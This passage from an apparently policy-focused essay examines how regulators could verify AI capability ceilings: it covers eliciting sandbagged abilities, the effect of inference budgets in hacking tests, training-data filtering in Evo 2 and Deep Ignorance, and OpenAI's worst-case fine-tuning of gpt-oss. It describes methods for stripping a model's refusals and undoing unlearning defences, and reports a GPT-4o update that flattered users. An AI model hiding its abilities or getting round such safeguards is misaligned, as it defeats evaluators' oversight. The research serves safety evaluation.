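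Fine-tuning is not always the best method, though. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on models with both kinds of lock. These are the accuracies for one base model:

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 27% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57% | 61% |
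| Fine-tuning, two versions | 28% and 39% | 55% and 58% |

An inspector who only fine-tuned would have badly underrated the first model, and one who only put examples in the prompt would have underrated the second. So inspectors should try several methods and judge each model by its best result.

Training a small number of parameters can bring out much of a model's latent ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of the gap. According to *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard.

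That could help two inspectors agree on whether a model already had an ability. They would fine-tune it on very little data and see how far it improved. Whether the ability was already there or newly taught matters less for enforcement, because a model that a stranger can cheaply teach to design a weapon is still a risk, even if it could not do so on the day of the inspection.

### Gains after training

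A model with nothing hidden can still improve after its test. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues measured such improvements by the compute-equivalent gain. If developers trained a model with compute C, and would have needed compute C′ to train one that did equally well without the improvement, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

One of their examples is a program that picks the best of a model's solutions to a maths problem. Training that program to judge each step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. Using about 200 times as much compute to train the model had raised it by 20 points. If equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points, the gain is

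200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The unit applies to only one task at a time. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tests.

Recent studies measure the effect of inference compute directly, by letting the same model work for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results from hacking tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. New models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.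 That is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add around 5.4 points. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, which almost any attacker could afford.

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the hacking tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

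Extra compute does not help with every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
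| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on them varied a lot between models. The two programming benchmarks already had generous budgets, so there was less to gain. HealthBench's usual budget was not generous, yet every model levelled off within it.

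AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when a model can check its own work. The experiment's results fit this. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without. A hacker gets such feedback automatically, because an attack either works or doesn't. Someone trying to make a pathogen might wait weeks to learn that a step had failed, so I expect more compute to help less there.

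Better scaffolds add to these gains, as MAI-DxO did for GPT-5.5 in medicine. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast that by early 2026, agents with basic scaffolds would solve 54% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the best-equipped agents 87%. The difference shows how much specialists thought an inspector could miss by using a basic scaffold.

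### What a run of failures proves

Suppose an inspector gives a model n independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 failures, p is 2.95%. For 300, it is 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ n.

Under a limit of 1%, an attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If the true rate is 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that costs $3,000. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the inspector would need about 30,000 failures in a row, which would cost about $300,000 for a single task.

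The limit also applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget that the inspector used. A model that failed 300 times with a budget of 2.5 million tokens might still succeed often with 50 million.

A limit on the success rate from 300 attempts at one hacking puzzle also doesn't carry over to other tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, since a less varied set might leave out the kind of task the AI fails. An inspector enforcing a ceiling would worry instead that the set leaves out the kind of task the AI can do. METR's enlarged collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model tried each of these once and failed them all, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 9%.

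### Models that outgrow their tests

These calculations assume that the model fails, but the newest models often pass. A test can establish an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that are too hard for the model. If the model passes nearly everything, the inspector learns only a lower limit on its ability.

This is why METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing one task might have moved the central estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long a task takes. One attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could spare that much time.

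AISI has the same trouble with hacking. It found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its main set, which take a person up to 12 hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI sensibly keeps the limit so that it can compare models and track progress, but a regulator needs to know what the models can do without it.

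Companies' own tests are also becoming too easy to measure what the strongest models can do. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to see how well it could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic noted that the test appeared saturated.

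When a model reaches the top of the available tests, its developer has to rely on judgment. After Claude Opus 4.6 did so on Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. These judgments may well be right, but an outside inspector cannot repeat them, and the people who made them work for a company that wants to release the model.

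### Leaving room for what the test missed

Regulators could respond by assuming that every test misses some of a model's abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that restrictions apply before a model reaches a worrying level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks.

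AISI's results suggest roughly how large a buffer should be. Suppose a law forbids models that can reliably complete 14-hour hacking tasks, and inspectors can use only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They would have to block any model that reaches about two hours in their tests. A limit on training compute could also include a buffer. To allow for later improvements worth a fivefold increase in compute, a regulator would set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Either buffer would also ban some useful models that would never have reached the forbidden level.

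Better access for evaluators would let regulators use a smaller buffer. A tester who can only send prompts might never unlock a model that training on one demonstration would unlock. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, describes the practice of keeping versions of a model for testing that rarely refuse requests and may have extra fine-tuning in the abilities that cause concern. Independent evaluators would need the same versions, or permission to fine-tune the model themselves.

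The law would also have to specify how much effort inspectors put into testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checked whether companies' testing matches the efforts of likely attackers. It gave one company 75% on this point because the company's policy promised fine-tuning, tools and better prompts but left out details such as how much compute the fine-tuning would use. Without such figures, two competent inspectors could put in different amounts of effort and reach different verdicts on the same model. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra compute stops enabling models to complete new tasks. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of high-compute runs from runs that use less compute.

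The Forum also suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time and setting dates for reassessment, because new techniques often appear soon after a model's release. This works for hosted models, because a company can restrict them if a later test goes badly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its buffer has to cover whatever techniques people discover later.

The Forum describes another approach that might work better under a ceiling than it does today. Developers compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe, and look for signs that the new one is weaker. If a model has been in public use for several years, far more people have tried to get dangerous help from it than any inspector could hire. Some of that evidence also applies to a new model that scores consistently lower on the relevant tests. The comparison is less reassuring if the new model has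 a narrow strength that the tests don't cover, and a better scaffold could make both models dangerous.

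## Leaving dangerous data out of training: Evo 2 and Deep Ignorance

A failed test is better evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model never had a chance to learn it. Developers can try to ensure this by filtering the pretraining data, which means removing material on a dangerous subject before training starts. If this works, the model lacks the ability, like the infant in the diamond comparison, at least until someone teaches it.

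Two projects from 2025 tried this in biology. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, left certain viruses out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left text about hazardous biology out of the training data for a set of language models. Both teams published their models' weights, so others could try to put the missing knowledge back.

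### What Evo 2 does and what its makers left out

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but its text is DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe how they trained it to predict the next letter. The largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters, so its training took

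6 × (4.03 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

more than twice the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so a model that has learned which sequences are common in nature can estimate which changes are likely to do damage. A researcher gives Evo 2 the normal and mutated versions of a gene and compares the probabilities the model assigns them. For BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating benign mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). It can also write new DNA, including sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

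Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They planned to publish the weights, code and training data, and did not want to spread the ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

Brixi and colleagues then tested whether the exclusion had made Evo 2 worse at modelling eukaryotic viruses. Its perplexity on their genomes was high, meaning that it predicted the sequences badly. Its probabilities also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses, although they did for human and bacterial proteins. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results matched the real ones no better than chance. They warned, however, that further training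 for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

### How well the gap survived fine-tuning

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested that possibility on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on genomes of viruses that infect people and another, as a control, on bacteriophage genomes. They withheld their code and parts of the method because the work could help someone misuse such models.

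They measured each version's perplexity on the viruses used for fine-tuning and on 12 other human-infecting viruses that they had held back. A model that guessed at random among four letters would have a perplexity of 4. They also tested whether each version could tell which mutations help SARS-CoV-2 evade antibodies. No version had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen mutation that helps the virus evade antibodies above a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

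| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the fine-tuning viruses | Perplexity on held-back viruses | Escape-mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 | no better than chance |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 | no better than chance |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 | 0.59 |

The large fall to 2.16 is not very informative, because the model had trained on those genomes and may have memorised parts of them. On the held-back viruses, the typical probability the model gave the correct letter rose only from about 26% to 28%. The difference from the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 12 viruses.

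The score of 0.59 is better evidence that the model learned something general about viruses. But the fine-tuned model did worse than an existing specialised tool, which scored 0.8 on the same task. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have weakened it, and they tested only prediction, not design. Their experiment shows that fine-tuning can narrow the gap, but not that it can close it completely.

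*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using different tests. Fine-tuning quickly recovered some of the excluded knowledge, for example when the model had to generalise between species in the same genus. The model's internal activity also seemed to contain some relevant information before any fine-tuning, perhaps because viruses share features with the organisms they infect, and those organisms' genomes stayed in the training data.

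Evo 2 also shows the risk of relying on task scope. It takes in DNA and puts out DNA, so it is about as narrow as AlphaFold 2. The European Commission would probably not treat it as general-purpose, although its training used over 20 times the 10²³ FLOP threshold. But its one domain includes both vaccines and pathogens. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome models have already produced working bacteriophages that differ substantially from natural ones, though it adds that a fluent sequence is not necessarily a feasible organism. A regulator that approves systems because they do only one kind of task could therefore approve a dangerous one. Excluding viruses from the training data reduces this danger, but Black and colleagues note that it may also hold back vaccine design.

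### Filtering the text for a language model

Removing a subject from ordinary text is harder, because the documents have no species labels to filter by. O'Brien and colleagues began with a keyword search. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and went straight into the training data. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of pretraining and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. This review took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

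Deep Ignorance trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using filtered text for some and unfiltered text for one as a comparison. To see what the filter had removed, the team tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the test, in which they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

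Deep Ignorance then tested whether fine-tuning could undo the filter, training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed, over about 10,000 small updates to the weights. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid safeguards based on circuit breaking.

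The filter did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking did not. The two methods therefore complement each other, though no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right abstract may not need the model. That is reassuring for a small model that can only repeat what it reads, but less so for a stronger one that could search for hundreds of papers, combine them and explain how to apply them.

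### Why the two results look different

At first sight, Deep Ignorance succeeded and Evo 2's exclusion partly failed. For comparison, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance and cost less than $80, even for the largest model.

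| | Evo 2, tested by Black and colleagues | Protein models of Maiwald and colleagues | Language models of O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral proteins | Text on hazardous biology |
| Parameters | 7 billion | up to 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Unfiltered version to compare with | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of fine-tuning | Partial recovery | Nearly full recovery | Resistance up to 305 million tokens |
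| Compute for the fine-tuning | Not comparable | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the largest | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The last figure comes from the rule of thumb: 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹. So the filter that "resisted" and the one that "failed" faced about the same amount of computation. The two papers differ mostly in their point of comparison, which for O'Brien and colleagues is earlier safeguards that often gave way within a few hundred steps, and for Maiwald and colleagues is an attacker's budget. Maiwald and colleagues infer from the Deep Ignorance result that about 10,000 steps would recover the lost performance, and estimate that this would cost less than $100.

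That is about 0.06% of the compute used to train the language model. If the American bill counted any modification using less than 5% of the original compute as easy, a developer could not rely on this filter to comply.

The size of the gap affects how much fine-tuning it takes to close it. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning but needed more tokens in total because they had further to catch up. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model scored about 50% on the standard biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, so the gap might have been larger for a stronger model. Nobody knows how large Evo 2's gap is, because no version of it was trained on the missing viruses.

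For an attacker, data may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The genetic sequences that Arc left out are public, but a good collection of text on hazardous biology is much harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless set they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would need expert help to build a dangerous one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data are public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. It also describes AI assistants as a way to remove such safeguards, which suggests that the skill needed may become less of an obstacle.

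Related knowledge left in the data can fill part of the gap. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones, which trained on no viral proteins, improved about 36% as much, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%. A ceiling set by filtering can therefore rise as models grow, even if the filter stays the same. The keyword filter for text probably left less related knowledge in the data, because it also removed many harmless documents that used the same terms.

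The kind of model may matter as well. Fine-tuning a DNA or protein model on new sequences continues its pretraining, and the tests measure the same skill that pretraining develops. A language model has to answer questions using facts from its training text, so it may need training on a fact in many forms before it can use it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the effect of model type is hard to separate from the effect of the difference in data.

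When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses in the protein experiments, the models got worse mainly at those groups and could not make up the loss from the others. Controlling access to the most dangerous data might therefore help. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for such controls and proposes sorting pathogen data into tiers by risk. They would help most with data that researchers have not published yet, since governments cannot recall sequences that people have already copied.

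### Finer filters and removable parts

A filter that discards whole documents loses useful text along with the dangerous passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in Deep Ignorance could catch 98% of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44%, meaning that 56 of every 100 documents it removed would be harmless.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models could read the rest of a document but did not learn to predict the flagged words. As a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, they removed medicine and tried to keep biology. They expressed the result as a slowdown:

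slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents caused a roughly 30-fold slowdown, and filtering tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold one. The slowdown grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences.

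Another approach, gradient routing, leaves the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. Normally, each example changes weights throughout the network. With gradient routing, examples on the dangerous subject change only the part set aside for them, and developers set its weights to zero after training. In the original paper, *Gradient Routing* (2024), researchers applied this to 20 virology-related tokens in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on a set of hazardous biology texts and only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

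Shilov and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient. They then counted how many tokens of biology each model had to read before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

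| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking was therefore no harder to reverse than a strict filter. Its main advantage is that labelling mistakes do less harm. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, unlabelled examples on the dangerous subject still mostly changed the part of the model that the researchers later deleted, apparently because that part had already specialised in the subject. They saw less leakage into the rest of the network as models grew, but tested only models of up to 64 million parameters.

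*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four removable parts, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a part worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data from the start. Because a developer can switch each part on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. A company could give a hospital a version with the virology part and everyone else a version without it. If this method were used to enforce a capability ceiling, however, the complete model would still exist on the company's servers, so the public would depend on the company's security. Roland and colleagues also tested resistance to attempts to restore the removed knowledge, but with only about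 half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of it.

### Facts, habits and general skills

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering removed hazardous biology but has had mixed results with toxic language. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. A model needs particular facts to explain how a pathogen spreads, but it can be rude using words it learned from ordinary text.

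An experiment by Roland and colleagues with children's stories suggests that filtering does little when a model can learn the same skill from the remaining data. They sorted the stories into 48 topics and left some topics out of training, including "A Deadline or Time Limit". The filtered model predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65% of its training, a slowdown of only about 1.5. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the slowdown for medicine was over 7,000. The models and filters were too different for a precise comparison, but most of the gap seems to exist because the other stories contain almost everything a model needs to predict a story about a deadline, while non-medical text seldom gives the name and dose of a drug.

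Planning helps a model predict recipes, court judgments, repair manuals and novels, so a developer who wanted to filter out the text that teaches it would have to discard most of the text that makes the model useful. Even a filter for a specific subject can miss skills that the model learns from other text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge as a proxy for medical ability, and that some text may contribute to the ability without containing the knowledge.

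Hacking probably falls somewhere in between. Roland and colleagues trained a removable part of their model on cybersecurity research papers, then measured how well the model predicted such papers with that part removed. They did not test whether the model could break into a computer. A model trained on a lot of ordinary code may still detect that a program fails to check a password, even if its training data included no security papers.

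The same problem would limit a filter aimed at recursive self-improvement. If a developer left out papers on neural networks, the model would know less about how to train one. But it would still learn programming, statistics and experimental design from the remaining text, and it could look up the missing papers. The Deep Ignorance models could use a text they had never trained on when it was included in the prompt, and they were far weaker than today's leading models. The more capable a general-purpose model is, the less a gap in its training data is likely to limit it.

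## Fine-tuning open-weight models: OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can undo a bad release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People download it over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot delete their copies, watch how they use them or stop them from training the model further. A capability ceiling on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand further training by anyone with a computer and suitable data, for as long as copies exist.

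OpenAI tried to find out in advance what such people could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with OpenAI's closed models and with other open ones. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported a test like this before release.

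### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker understood machine learning, had good training software, could collect specialist data and could spend at least $1 million on computing. The attacker could improve gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP at the speed in the European Commission's example. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The attacker could therefore add about 18% to the original training compute. This is below the one-third threshold in the EU's rule on modified models but nine times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

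The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed as capable as before. They then trained one version to answer biology questions with the help of web searches and specialist data, and another to solve 264 hacking puzzles. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to raise it to that level.

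OpenAI calls that threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both fields, which made o3 a useful comparison.

### What the training achieved

Between them, the paper and the model card that OpenAI published with gpt-oss give expert scores for four kinds of biology question.

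| Questions | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

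In the paper, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other three sets. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

The hacking version hardly improved. It scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it was still about 3 points behind o3. No model, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The fine-tuned model mostly failed for reasons that weren't specific to hacking, such as managing its time badly, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach.

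An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of puzzles solved within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If p is 20% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 16 attempts solve 97% of the puzzles. If α is 0.5, they solve only 59%. For the real model, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for flaws could afford that many, but someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention.

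### Removing refusals and adding abilities

Removing refusals from an open-weight model takes little compute because the model already has the ability it declines to use, whereas adding an ability means teaching it something new. In OpenAI's tests, the released model scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned one beat the experts. The model did not refuse the questions on laboratory procedures, so removing refusals could not raise its score, and it stayed below the experts even after training on similar problems. It never refused the hacking tests either, and extra training did little to improve its results on them.

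To check whether an open-weight model is below a ceiling, an inspector should therefore measure what it can do with its refusals removed. OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data and roughly halved some of the biology material. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction.

### The decision to publish, and METR's objections

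OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also argued that publishing the model would add little danger, because another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison, if anything, overstated how capable gpt-oss was relative to them.

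METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those. For example, OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA and fixed a problem that had inflated the scores on that test.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. This mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so the verdict on o3, and therefore on gpt-oss, seemed to depend heavily on that one test. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models and safeguards together. When METR raised the point again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. However good the experiment was, the ceiling is poorly specified, because two competent inspectors could study every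 score in the paper and still disagree about whether a slightly stronger model would reach High.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review under a nondisclosure agreement. METR said this requirement did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

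Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument that other open models were nearly as good. If each developer may publish a model slightly better than the last, a series of small steps could take open models past any limit. On Epoch AI's capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. By January 2026 an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.5, had reached 148.2. Its difference from o3 is well within the index's margin of error, but open models took less than six months to match the model that OpenAI had used as a comparison to show that gpt-oss was safe. A ceiling therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

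### How long the result stays valid

The experiment is good evidence of what an attacker with a few million dollars could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025. It is much better evidence than a test of the released version, because OpenAI had some of the best training software in the world and strong reasons to look for problems before releasing the weights.

The test is much weaker evidence about later attackers. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training sets were fairly small, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. METR adds that a biology company might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from the improved version. OpenAI excluded this possibility from the review.

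Falling costs make the problem worse. Suppose the compute needed for a given improvement drops threefold a year, the cautious rate that MIRI's treaty assumes for training in general. An attacker with $1 million three years after release could then achieve what would have cost

$1 million × 3³ = $27 million

on the day of release. A developer who wanted its test to cover that attacker would have to spend $27 million on the simulated attack, and would still miss any method that nobody had invented yet.

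### Attempts to make weights resist

A developer could instead try to make the weights hard to modify. One approach is unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. In 2024 Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of questions used as a proxy test for knowledge useful to weapon makers, along with an unlearning method to test on it. The method scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it nearly unchanged on other text.

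The same year, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In this method, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make the attacks less effective.

The inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but independent tests have been discouraging. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can undo the leading unlearning methods within dozens of training steps, and outside testers have not confirmed that any defence withstands more than several hundred. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the results depend heavily on the details of the attack, so a defence may withstand one version and fail against another. The defences that held up better usually removed much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

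Che and colleagues (2025) used the same attacks to measure more rigorously what a model can do. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) standardised this kind of testing in *TamperBench*. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. A grader then rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. Every model, including five versions with special defences (one of which used TAR), scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. These scores measure refusals, so they don't show whether the attacks would also restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

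Casper and colleagues doubt that even a much better defence would be a serious obstacle, because thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and with enough data an attacker can undo any safeguard. Even perfect resistance to fine-tuning would not stop an attacker with the right expertise from training a model like gpt-oss from scratch, for about $5.5 million at the price assumed earlier, or from fine-tuning somebody else's unprotected model for far less.

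### Identical answers from different weights

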